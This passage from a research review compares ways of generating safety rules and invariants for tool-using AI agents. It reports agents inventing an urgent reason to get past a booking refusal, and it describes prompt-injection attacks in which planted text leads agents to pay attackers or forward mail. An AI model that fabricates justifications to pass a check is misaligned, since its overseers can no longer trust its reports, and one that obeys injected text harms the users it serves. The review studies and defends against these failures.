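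Mondl and colleagues measured coverage on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with medical records. Yining Hong and others had already written a policy of 88 rules for it and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules, including runs in which the hand-coded rules were active and prevented every violation they covered. The Cedar rules still blocked 167 of 300 such runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 on adversarial ones. Mondl and colleagues conclude that the generated rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones, though they infer this from the blocked runs and did not count how many of the 88 rules were covered. Of the 29 rules that blocked at least one call, Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed 14 from the code of an existing server to make the comparison fair.

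These figures are not evidence that the rules are correct. Across three versions of the agent, 259 runs on ordinary tasks tried to write to a medical record, and the Cedar rules blocked 253 of them. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get the user's confirmation before a write. The rules may accurately translate a strict policy, but a single rule banning all writes would have blocked all 259 runs, so the high block rate doesn't show whether they do.

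Cedar judges each request separately, which makes it awkward for rules about the order of calls. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, translate a procedural manual and the tool schemas into two kinds of constraint. *Temporal constraints* govern the order of calls. For example, a manual for booking business trips requires the agent to check the distance before it books anything:

¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y)

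The symbol W means "weak until". The formula forbids train and flight bookings from x to y until the agent has checked the distance between x and y. If the agent never checks, the bookings stay forbidden. The formula needs the variables because checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago shouldn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The same operator could express "read a file before overwriting it" if the formula exempted new files.

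*Argument constraints* govern the values in a call:

class = business → business_allowed(h, x, y)

One rule lets the agent book business class only if the trace so far shows an urgent reason and a lack of economy seats on that route. Anand and colleagues found that agents often invented an urgent reason after the booking tool refused them. MENTOR therefore uses another model to extract the reason from the user's request before the first tool call, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by making one up. In the same tests, Progent, a system in which a model writes rules during each interaction, checked only that the travel class was valid, so it allowed bookings with invented reasons.

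To check the translation, MENTOR has a second model write sample traces from the manual and label each as compliant or not. A program compares those labels with the results of applying the formal rules and reports any disagreements, which the models then resolve by consulting the manual. Anand and colleagues treat agreement as some evidence, but not proof, that the rules are faithful to the manual. They used Claude Opus 5 for the whole loop, so the translator and the tester could misread a sentence in the same way, and the program would then report no disagreement.

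MENTOR keeps the manual's original sentence with each rule. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent that sentence and suggests an allowed call. With GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, the share of tasks completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 62% to 77% in an operations domain, which includes installing software, and from 21% to 40% in a retail domain. The manual supplied the prohibitions, so these gains don't show how well a model could infer prohibitions from schemas.

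Anand and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the rules and concluded that writing them requires a strong model, but their evidence is mixed. With Qwen3 as the agent in the operations domain, 64% of tasks succeeded in all three attempts under rules from Opus 5, 68% under rules from GPT-5.5, and 34% under rules from Claude Sonnet. In the retail domain, Sonnet's rules did best, at 46%, compared with 39% for each of the others.

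The model that interprets requests and tool results while the agent works can matter even more, because the formal rules depend on the facts it supplies. In a third domain, with the same agent, the rate of success in all three attempts was 80% with GPT-4.1 as the interpreter and 2% with Llama 3.1.

### Starting from the people affected

In the System-Theoretic Process Analysis that Doshi and colleagues propose, human analysts start from what people could lose. In their calendar example, this produces a duty as well as a prohibition. The agent must tell the other people at a meeting about any change, because they value timely communication. Doshi and colleagues first write this as a requirement in English, that the agent shall promptly notify all other attendees. They then replace "promptly" with a definite order of calls, which gives a specification that a program can check. Every call to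 `update_event` must be followed directly by one `send_email` to each attendee.

A policy can use the specifications in four ways. A blocklist forbids some sequences of calls or flows of data, a "mustlist" requires others, an allowlist lets safe ones proceed without interruption, and doubtful cases go to the user for confirmation. This makes conflicts between rules easier to see. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as an example of a cautious policy, blocking all email after the agent has listed the user's events. Combined with the duty to notify attendees, this rule would prevent the agent from looking up a meeting and then properly rescheduling it.

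To enforce such rules, a program needs information about which data is private and which tools send data out. Doshi and colleagues propose extending MCP to require servers to label each tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far its output can be trusted. So far they have tested the idea only in a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems and searching them for violations. The search quickly found leaks of private data when the model lacked the policies, but found none within the bounds it explored once they were added. Harmless sequences of calls were still possible under the policies. This shows that the example is consistent, but not that a team of people would find the right hazards for a real agent.

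The four designs differ most in where they get their idea of harm:

| Design | Input | Output | How the designers check the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Cong | The agent's tools and instructions | Unsafe sequences of calls, tests and SELinux constraints | Repeat the harmful test |
| Mondl and colleagues | Agent instructions, tool definitions and policy documents | Cedar access rules | Cedar's analyser and a second model |
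| Anand and colleagues | A procedural manual and tool schemas | Temporal and argument constraints | Compare verdicts on sample traces |
| Doshi and colleagues | People's values and possible losses | Limits on data flows and the order of calls | Search a formal model |

People and models can also do the analysis together. GPT-5.2 drafted the 88-rule medical policy, and Hong and colleagues then expanded it using the same kind of hazard analysis that Doshi and colleagues recommend.

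### Schema format and safety judgement

The format of a tool's description may affect how well a model recognises danger. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite each of 400 harmful requests involving tools as a similar but harmless one. They then examined how three small open models represented the requests internally.

Earlier research had found a direction in models' internal activations that is associated with refusing. Pan and colleagues scored each request by how far the model's activations pointed in that direction, then used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

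| What the model saw | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat message | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| The message with an agent's role and instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| The same, with tool schemas | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same, with the tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| The same, with schemas full of nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

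Schemas caused most of the drop in scores, and converting them to plain text reversed much of it. Replacing the meaningful words with nonsense while keeping the format helped very little, so the cause seems to be the format rather than what the tools do. Padding the chat message to a similar length reduced the scores only slightly, so length doesn't explain the drop either. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use may teach models to treat a schema as a cue to act.

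Another experiment tested whether the change that the schema format causes in the model's activations affects its behaviour. With the schemas in place, Llama refused 5% of harmful requests and made a harmful tool call for the other 95%. Subtracting the average change from the activations raised refusals to 47.5% and reduced harmful calls to 45%. Doubling the strength of the subtraction mostly produced garbled output.

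SafeKeep has the model judge whether each request is safe using plain-text descriptions of the tools. If the model considers it safe, the agent carries it out with the original schemas. SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%. In a separate test of prompt injection, it reduced the attack success rate from 25.6% to 2.5%.

Some of the improvement came from simply adding a judgement step. In a control that kept the schema format during that step, the models refused 45.0% of harmful requests on average. The extra benefit of plain text varied greatly between models. Llama refused 6.2% of harmful requests in the control and 72.2% with SafeKeep, while Gemini 3.1 Flash went only from 70.5% to 79.5%. GPT-5.4 mini refused fewer harmful requests with SafeKeep (57.4%) than in the control (66.4%), although it handled more requests correctly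 when harmful and harmless ones were counted together. The format may matter less for stronger models, at least when the request itself is harmful. For basic prompt injections, plain text still reduced the attack success rate on Gemini from 32.8% to 0.4%.

Pan and colleagues measured whether models refuse harmful requests, and a model that does this badly might still be good at listing a tool's hazards. Even so, it would cost little to ask for hazards with a plain description:

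```
write_file(path, content)
- Write text to a file. Replaces any existing file.
```

The model could then return to the full schema to write the formal rule, since the plain version leaves out the argument types and doesn't mark which inputs are required.

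## Whether one rule can hold for every task and every user

A *standing rule* applies to every call an agent makes, whatever the user has asked for. A *task policy* is a set of permissions that a person or a model writes for one user request and drops when the request is finished. Safety invariants are standing rules, so asking a model to propose them only makes sense if some limits hold across tasks.

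A single rule may not hold for every task, because the same tool call can be necessary in one task and harmful in another. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that can call `send_money`. If the user asks it to refund the person who sent them money last week, it has to make a payment. If the user asks for a summary of their inbox, a payment is probably theft, perhaps because one of the emails contained a prompt injection.

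### The argument against fixed rules

Tiffany and colleagues conclude that fixed rules can't usefully bound a general-purpose agent. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The only purpose of a general-purpose agent that anyone can fix in advance is to do what the user asks.
2. Some calls are right for one request and wrong for another, as with the refund and the inbox summary.
3. A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same call under both requests.
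4. The rule therefore either allows theft during the inbox summary or blocks the refund.

This argument is like the one about Ana and Ben, but with two requests instead of two owners, and it is harder to answer. Even an author who knew everything about the user couldn't write the rule, because the same user wants a refund on Monday and a summary on Tuesday.

The argument is sound for rules that try to mark out exactly what an agent should do, but a safety invariant has a smaller job. Let A(r) be the set of calls that are appropriate for request r. A standing rule S that never causes a false block must allow every appropriate call for every request:

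S ⊇ A(r₁) ∪ A(r₂) ∪ A(r₃) ∪ …

The refund belongs to this union, so S has to allow the same payment during an inbox summary. Standing rules will therefore let some wrong calls through. This is not a reason to avoid using them against other wrong calls, since S can exclude any payment that no request would ever justify.

### Paying only known recipients

How much a standing rule can exclude depends on what it checks. A rule that checks only the tool name `send_money` must allow all payments or none. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that compiles written policies into rules. Its tests include a rule that checks the recipient and lets the agent pay only people whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. This rule allows the refund and stops a payment to a stranger during the inbox summary.

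Yu and colleagues tested an agent on the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attackers' instructions in the data an agent reads while it works. The agent ran on gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model. With no defence, 46.5% of 288 attacks succeeded. None succeeded under three rules: the recipient rule, a ban on passwords that didn't come from the user, and a ban on changes the user didn't request. Three rules were enough because seven of the nine attack goals depend on who receives the money.

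The remaining gap is the one expected from the argument. In 8 of 288 trials, the agent made an injected payment to someone already in the transaction history. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 trials and cost the user $41,250. Of that, $40,000 left the account during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

The rule against unrequested changes should have stopped those payments. It applies to every task, and because it refers to the user's request, it can in principle allow a payment in one task and block the same payment in another. But something has to work out what the user requested, and the program that Yu and colleagues used for this counts any payment to a known recipient as requested. Interpreting the request is the difficult part in applying such a rule, as it is in writing a task policy.

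The recipient rule also blocks legitimate actions. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the rule blocks the payment because the payee's account number appears only in the bill. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with 16 tasks a drop of that size could be chance. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a similar drop with a strict list of approved payees. On a small set of banking tasks, the list reduced success from 100% to 80% for two recent models by blocking a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Neither model had fallen for the attacks without the list, so in that test the list lowered success without preventing any attacks.

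Outside banking, such rules can reduce task success much more. When Yu and colleagues applied similar rules about channels, users and web addresses to AgentDojo's Slack tasks, success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Those tasks often require the agent to act on names and links found in messages, which count as suspicious under the rules. Allowing only known recipients is therefore a reasonable standing rule for a bank account, but a poor one for an assistant that must follow up on what it reads.

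### How models write task policies

Conseca, Progent and Sapien each give a model the user's request and the tools' documentation, and ask it for a policy. The model writes the initial policy before the agent reads any outside data, so a prompt injection in an email can't influence that policy. A program then checks the agent's tool calls against the policy. The systems differ mainly in what their policies can express.

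*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, in which a model writes a policy for an agent's use of tools. The model's input includes "trusted context", information the developer thinks attackers can't alter, such as file names and the user's known email addresses. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, which text patterns the arguments must match, and why.

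One example Conseca policy covers the request to read new work emails and answer any urgent ones. The agent may send email only if the sender matches `alice`, the recipient matches `@work.com` and the subject contains "urgent". The stated reason for the recipient rule is that the recipient must be one of the users in the work email list, but the pattern is looser and accepts any address containing `@work.com`, including `eve@work.com.example.net`. The subject rule is too strict, because it would block a reply with the subject "Re: server down". Conseca relies on reviewers to notice when a reason and a pattern disagree.

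Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 20 office tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 under a standing rule that banned only deletion, and none under a standing rule that banned every change. They also planted an email asking for messages about urgent security problems to be forwarded to a workplace address. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, whereas the ban on deletion always allowed it. Both standing rules are crude, but a more careful one that limited email to workplace addresses would also have allowed the forwarding.

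Conseca checks each call separately. For the refund, it can allow `send_money`, but it can't link the payment to a transaction that the agent hasn't looked up yet.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the policy during the task. Its rules allow or forbid a call based on the call's arguments, using comparisons, lists of values and text patterns. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. After the agent looks up last week's transactions, a model could add the condition that `send_money` may pay only the account that sent the money.

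The data that prompts an update may contain an injection, so Progent checks each update with a solver, a program that settles logical questions. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update that would permit something new needs approval from a person or from settings chosen beforehand. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed such approval. However, this protection depends on the initial policy. If that policy lets the agent pay anyone, the solver will accept an update that restricts payments to the attacker's account without approval, because the update only narrows what the agent may do.

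With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate across AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when it approved every expansion automatically. The initial policies alone reduced it to 2.5%. Progent can also combine standing rules with task-specific ones. People can write the standing rules, called generic policies, and a call that these rules forbid stays forbidden even if the task policy allows it.

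Sapien's policies describe permitted sequences of calls. A policy for the refund might look like this:

```
list_transactions@past . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_me),
                                    amount=PREDICATE(was_paid))
```

The dot means "then", and `@past` stores the result of the first call. `paid_me` and `was_paid` are short Python functions, also written by the model, that check whether the recipient and the amount appear in last week's transactions. The agent can make one payment, and only after looking up the history. Because each function checks only one argument, this version would still let the agent send one person the amount another had paid.

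The language can also express choices, repetition and subtasks whose steps may alternate. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the policy can contain permission to fetch the list, followed by a gap that the model fills with a further policy once the list arrives. For conditions that code can't check, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, the policy can ask a model a yes-or-no question.

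The model needs to know what the tools return before it can write conditions on earlier results. Tiffany and colleagues supply schemas that include output types, which most published tools don't specify.

### A test with a hijacked agent

Tests of prompt injection usually measure the agent's own resistance and the strength of the rules together. Tiffany and colleagues separated the two by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent completely, then checking whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every yes-or-no question to a model gets the answer the attacker wants, and that any gap filled from the attacker's data allows everything.

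They ran this analysis on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools. The policies came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. For comparison, the same models wrote a simple list of permitted tools for each task. The table shows the share of attacks that the policies ruled out:

| Benchmark | Attacks per model | List of tools | Sapien |
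|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks (Gemini 3.8 Flash only) | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that has nothing to do with the user's task, so even a rule that only lists the allowed tools stops most of them. Toolathlon has no attacks of its own, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote attack goals that misuse the tools each task requires. Conditions on arguments and the order of calls make the most difference against these attacks.

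Only some of the results behind these percentages are proven. An attack is impossible if the policy bans a tool the attack requires. In other cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched for a way to carry out the attack without breaking the policy, and people judged what the automated checks left undecided.

More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depend on meaning, usually the meaning of the text the agent writes. For example, if the user wants a file summarising interview feedback, the policy must let the agent write that file, and a hijacked agent can change a rejection to a "strong hire". Only 1.8% of the remaining attacks on AgentDojo, and 16% on Toolathlon, were possible because the model wrote a less strict policy than the policy language allowed, so a better policy writer would prevent relatively few of them.

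The policies had a small effect on how many ordinary tasks agents completed. With Sapien, agents completed 1 to 5 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a policy, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy. Failures often came from wrong guesses about data that the policy writer hadn't seen. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". The policies had a larger effect on time. An average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without a policy.

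### When the request doesn't name the recipient

Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the same banking tasks as their own system, with gemma-4-26B as both the agent and the policy writer:

| | Attack success | Ordinary task success | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent, generated policies | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS, standing rules | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

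Progent stopped most of the attacks, and 12 of the 16 that succeeded came from two requests, one to pay a bill "like last month" and one to pay the bill in a named file. The other 4 came from refund tasks in which the recipient appears only in the transaction history. None of these requests includes an account number. A policy written from the request has to allow a payment because the user asked for one, but without an account number to check against, it allows payments to any recipient, including the attacker.

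The standing rule blocked the attacker's account in all of these tasks because it checks the history and the user's own words rather than relying on the request to identify the payee. It still depends on how the user words the request, and it refused one legitimate payment because the user gave only the file's name and not the account number from the bill. For that request, the task policy let some attacks succeed, while the standing rule stopped them but left the bill unpaid.

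Sapien's language can handle a request to pay someone "like last month", since a policy can require the recipient to match an earlier payment. A policy can also require the account number to match the one in the bill, but that helps only if the attacker can't edit the bill. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that attacks on an undefended agent tended to succeed more often when the user's request was vaguer and left more for the agent to decide.

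Unnamed recipients explain the successful attacks, but they may not explain why ordinary task success dropped from 79.2% to 62.5%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to policies that were sometimes too narrow for the task. With only 16 tasks, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 31 percentage points, and the difference between Progent and NOMOS on ordinary tasks could be due to chance.

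The developers of a rival system also ran the rerun, and they used a much weaker model to write the policies than some of the models that Shi, He and colleagues tested. The rerun doesn't show that Progent's rule language is inadequate. In another comparison on AgentDojo, *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against Progent with hand-written policies. The weakness seems to come from generating a policy from a request that leaves out the crucial fact.

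Standing rules and task policies miss different unsafe calls, which is a good reason to use both. A task policy for summarizing an inbox would block all payments, including those to known recipients, which the standing rule allows. If the user says "pay the bill", the standing rule would block a payment to a stranger's account that the task policy lets through. But with both in place, a legitimate call would be blocked if either one wrongly rejected it.

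### Predicting what a user would allow

Even a clear request leaves room for personal preference. Two people can ask an agent to book the same flight and disagree about whether it may share a passport number. If a model could predict these preferences, it could fill in the parts of a rule that vary from user to user.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States which data an imaginary assistant could share with various tools. They then used OpenAI's o3-mini to predict the answers. Given only a person's demographics and attitudes to AI and privacy, the model was right 66.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77.7% with that person's answers on one to four earlier requests, and to 85.1% with their full history and suggestions based on similar users.

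The model's score of 66.9% is slightly below the roughly 69% that a program that always said yes would have scored, since 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were to allow sharing. The model's mistakes were less dangerous, though, because it wrongly approved about 31% of the requests that people had refused, while that program would have approved all of them. A full history reduced the model's rate to about 15%.

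The full system was right 94.4% of the time when it was highly confident, but it was highly confident on only 25.9% of requests. An agent that relied on those predictions would still have to ask the user about the other three-quarters.

Wu and colleagues also left the hardest cases out of the test. In these, participants decided for one occasion and asked the assistant to check again next time, instead of answering "always" or "never". On average, such cases made up more than half of the answers. Among the "always" and "never" answers, people disagreed most about sensitive data. They split almost evenly on account credentials but largely agreed about their music history. A model can therefore predict answers more accurately for less sensitive data, where a mistake would matter less.

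Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, found a similar pattern in 14,682 decisions by 307 people about smartphone permissions, such as whether an app may use the camera. The best of six models agreed with the majority of participants on 86% of the questions. Agreement with individual decisions was lower, at 66% for GPT-4o and 67% for Mistral Medium 3, and a short statement of the person's preferences raised it only to about 70%. The statement improved agreement by more than 50 percentage points for some people and reduced it by as much as 33 for others.

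Both studies concern access to data rather than actions like payments, so they are only indirect evidence about safety invariants.

People's first answers are also an imperfect standard. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of the decisions where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, along with its reasons. On reflection, participants sided with the model 49% of the time and against it 42%. They accepted 60% of its refusals of things they had allowed, but only 27% of its approvals of things they had refused. The model's explanations may have swayed some of them, but the difference is a reason to refuse, or ask the user, when a prediction is uncertain.

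## Accuracy of invariants that describe what software does

A claim about what software does is easier to check than a prediction about what a user wants, because anyone can run the software and see whether the claim fails, while a user may reconsider. Among the kinds of rules related to generated safety rules, behavioural invariants therefore have the best-measured accuracy. The models' task is also similar, since they read a description of some software, or its code, and propose conditions.

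### Conditions that no run has broken

Programs could infer likely invariants long before language models could. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes the best-known tool of this kind. Daikon generates candidate invariants by applying a fixed list of 75 kinds of condition, such as "x is never zero" or "this list is sorted", to the variables in a program. It keeps each candidate unless a value observed while the program runs contradicts it.

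Suppose a tool called `file_size` returns the size of a file in bytes, and Daikon considers four conditions on the result:

| Observed call | At least 0 | More than 0 | Even | Below 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `index.html` returns 4,210 | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| `style.css` returns 1,337 | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| `photo.jpg` returns 2,400,000 | Holds | Holds | Discarded | Fails |

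After three runs, two conditions remain. One of them, "more than 0", is false because an empty file has size 0, but none of the runs involved an empty file. Daikon also leaves out conditions that follow from stronger ones, so it would report only the false condition.

More runs help if they are varied. If a share p of all inputs would break a false condition, and the runs are independent random samples of those inputs, the condition survives n runs with probability

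(1 − p)ⁿ

If one file in 100 is empty, the invariant "more than 0" has a 61% chance of holding across 50 runs and a 5% chance of holding across 300. But if the test files never include an empty one, the invariant will hold however many runs there are.

In a real example from Ernst and colleagues, Daikon reported that a stack never contains a null element. The stack's code has no such requirement, but the tests had never put a null element there. Daikon uses a statistical test to remove patterns that could easily be coincidences, but this can't reveal a kind of input that the tests leave out. Ernst and colleagues still consider Daikon's report valuable because it draws attention to a gap in the tests.

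Early work on predicting invariants with language models relied on special training. *Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?* (2023) reports that fine-tuned models could predict invariants from source code about as well as a dynamic tool could infer them from five traces. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) adds that the training examples came from Daikon, and that the model reached 86% precision and recall against Daikon's output from 200 runs of each program. Those figures measure agreement with Daikon, so if a false invariant survived all 200 runs, omitting it would lower the model's measured recall.

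### Reading expectations from a specification

*SATORI* (Alonso, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) also proposes conditions without running the software, but its developers wrote the reference answers by hand. It starts from an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of a web service that resembles a tool schema but usually describes the responses in more detail.

SATORI sends the model one prompt for each field in a response. The prompt contains the names of the service and the operation, the field's name and type, and any description or example. The model answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the field should contain a web address or take one of a few specific values. For instance, the Yelp specification describes a `price` field whose value is one to four dollar signs. The model lists the four permitted values, and a program turns the list into a check on real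 responses. SATORI can propose 17 types of condition, each of which concerns a single field.

Alonso and colleagues built the answer key by labelling 1,816 response fields from 17 operations of 12 commercial services, including Spotify, YouTube and GitHub. They worked from the specifications and asked the providers about doubtful cases. The dataset, OKAMI, has 10,645 labels, but most apparently record that a condition does *not* apply. The published scores cover 8,481 judgements. GPT-4o correctly proposed nothing in 7,062 of them, and there were roughly 1,200 real conditions to find.

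GPT-4o was the best of the 21 models tested. It was right about 81.2% of the conditions it proposed (precision) and found 68.4% of those in the answer key (recall), for an F1 of 74.3%. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters scored below 55%, but most of the larger ones scored around 70%, and the open model Qwen2.5 32B came within about two points of GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, but the narrow range among the larger ones suggests that some of the remaining errors come from gaps in the specifications, which a better model can't fill by reading more carefully.

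Alonso and colleagues compared SATORI with AGORA+, an adaptation of Daikon for web services that infers conditions from recorded calls. With 50 calls per operation, AGORA+ had 76.8% precision, 63.2% recall and an F1 of 69.3% on the same types of condition. The answer key may favour SATORI slightly because it relies on the specifications that SATORI reads.

The overall scores are close, but the two tools find different things:

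| Condition on a field | AGORA+ precision | AGORA+ recall | SATORI precision | SATORI recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is a date | 100% | 72.9% | 95.4% | 100% |
| The text is one of a few values | 47.6% | 42.5% | 65.1% | 85.0% |
| The number has a certain minimum | 81.4% | 43.6% | 82.0% | 91.9% |
| The text has a fixed length | 81.9% | 83.6% | 59.6% | 28.6% |
| The list has a minimum size | 58.4% | 63.5% | 100% | 8.6% |
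| The list has a maximum size | 46.3% | 59.2% | 0% | 0% |

SATORI does well when a field's name or description suggests the invariant. A language model can infer that latitude can't go below −90, whereas 50 calls are unlikely to give AGORA+ a response with that value. AGORA+ does better on regularities that the specification doesn't mention, such as the maximum number of items a service returns in one list.

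Together the tools found 1,167 conditions, about 90% of the answer key. SATORI alone found 374 of these, AGORA+ alone found 329, and both found the other 464. But a combined list would also contain both tools' mistakes. If they never made the same mistake, the list's precision would be about 73%, lower than either tool's.

### Do the conditions catch faults?

A correct condition may still be of little use in a test. Alonso and colleagues changed one value in each of a set of real responses, without violating the specification, and checked the results against the valid conditions. SATORI had found more of the answer key than AGORA+, but its conditions detected fewer of the changes (31.1%) than AGORA+'s single-field conditions (38.5%).

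Even the complete answer key would have detected only 47.6% of the changes, because many errors don't break any condition on a single field. If a restaurant's rating changes from 4 to 3, the new value is still a valid rating. AGORA+ can also infer conditions that relate two values, such as the reported total being at least the number of businesses returned, and with those included it detected 51%. A tool with 100% recall on OKAMI, meaning it found every condition of the chosen types, would therefore still miss about half of these errors.

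When Alonso and colleagues ran each tool's valid conditions on the recorded responses, SATORI's exposed 18 real bugs, while AGORA+'s exposed 13 in at least one of ten repetitions but only 7 in all ten. In one case, the specification for the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, gives two fields the values "1" and "0", but the service returns "Y" and "N". A tool that learns only from responses can easily infer rules that accept such a fault as normal behaviour. The whole experiment with GPT-4o cost $5.11.

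Vimeo's specification limits a video's field of view to between 30 and 90, but SATORI's check found three videos above 90. Vimeo confirmed the inconsistency and planned to update the documentation. The responses showed that the claim that the field never exceeds 90 was false, but Vimeo had to decide whether to change the software or the claim.

A later test was much less favourable to SATORI. In *MASTOR*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) selected 50 operations from 13 open-source web services, made small changes to the services' code, and counted how many changes each tool's checks detected. SATORI detected 20.5% on average, excluding operations for which it had no score. MASTOR, which has models read the source code in several steps, detected 69.9%. Checks generated from a single prompt containing the source code detected 39.8%. MASTOR used DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, both much newer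 than GPT-4o.

One of the services looks up data about a country by its country code. It returns an error if the code has fewer than two characters or more than three, but this rule appears only in the source code. Differences in the types of condition covered may also explain part of the gap. About 61% of the rules MASTOR generated across the full benchmark concern status codes, which indicate whether a request succeeded, while SATORI's original catalogue covers only the fields of a response.

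Because MASTOR derives its rules from the source code, a rule could treat a fault already in that code as correct behaviour. Deng and colleagues' test can't reveal this problem because it measures whether the rules detect changes to the original code, so such a rule could still score highly. By contrast, SATORI could expose the error in the FDIC's service because the specification and the code disagreed.

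SATORI proposed no invariants for operations whose specification had no response schema. This would be a serious limitation for agents' tools, since most published tools lack an output schema.

### Letting the model write any condition

Daikon fills in templates, and SATORI's model answers questions from a list. In October 2026, Arvan and colleagues introduced Oca, which lets a model propose any true-or-false Java expression.

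Oca gives gpt-4.1-mini the code of a method (a function belonging to a class), together with the class's documentation, its fields and the signatures of its other methods. The model proposes up to five conditions that should hold at the start or end of the method. Oca discards those that won't compile, inserts the rest into the program, and runs the project's existing tests. Oca keeps a condition if the tests evaluate it at least once and the condition never fails.

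One method in Spring, a widely used Java framework, converts a collection into an object of another type. Oca reported this condition:

```java
!sourceType.isAssignableTo(targetType) || result == source
```

In other words, if the source already has a suitable type, the method returns it unchanged. Daikon can't express this because its templates don't include calls to a project's own methods. For the same method, it reported only that the conversion doesn't change one internal field. Across 11 projects, an average of 28% of Oca's surviving conditions called one of the project's own methods.

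This freedom also creates risks, since a condition is now model-written code that runs inside the program. It might change the program's data or never finish. Oca stops runs that hang, and if a test starts failing, it searches for the responsible condition and disables it. A side effect that doesn't make a test fail can still go undetected.

To measure validity, Arvan and colleagues sampled 50 surviving conditions from each tool, taken from 19 methods in six projects. Two reviewers judged the conditions without knowing which tool had produced each one, and a third person settled disagreements. They judged 9 of Oca's conditions (18%) and 38 of Daikon's (76%) to be false positives, meaning that the conditions had survived the tests but didn't follow from the code and the programmers' evident intentions.

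In 2007, Ernst and colleagues reported a much better result, with a program verifier able to prove over 95% of Daikon's conditions. The programs and the standard of validity were different, so neither figure describes Daikon's accuracy in general.

Both tools rely on the project's tests to remove false candidates, so much of the difference in the 2026 comparison probably comes from what they propose. Let t be the share of candidates that are true, and let s be the chance that a false candidate survives the tests. If every true candidate survives, the precision of the final list is

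t / (t + (1 − t)s)

As a hypothetical example, suppose s is 20% for both tools. The final precision is 83% if half of a model's candidates are true, but 21% if only 5% of a template library's candidates are true. The same tests can therefore produce a good list from one source and a poor list from another. A model that understands the code proposes fewer invariants that hold only by coincidence.

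Arvan and colleagues also tested whether the conditions could expose 25 bugs from five projects in Defects4J, a public collection of real Java faults with corrected versions. For each bug, the tools inferred conditions from the faulty program without the tests that reveal the bug. A condition exposed the bug if it failed when those tests ran but held throughout the corrected version's tests. For example, one method should never return a negative number, but a rounding error made it return one slightly below zero. Both tools had inferred that the result was at least zero, so both exposed the bug.

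Oca exposed 9 of the 25 bugs and Daikon exposed 4. Most of Oca's lead comes from one project, Collections, where it exposed all 5 bugs and Daikon exposed 1. On the other four projects, Oca exposed 4 bugs and Daikon exposed 3. Since Defects4J is public, the model may also have seen the corrected code during training. The evidence that Oca's conditions are more often valid is therefore stronger than the evidence that they expose more bugs. Neither test measures recall, because nobody listed all the conditions the programs needed.

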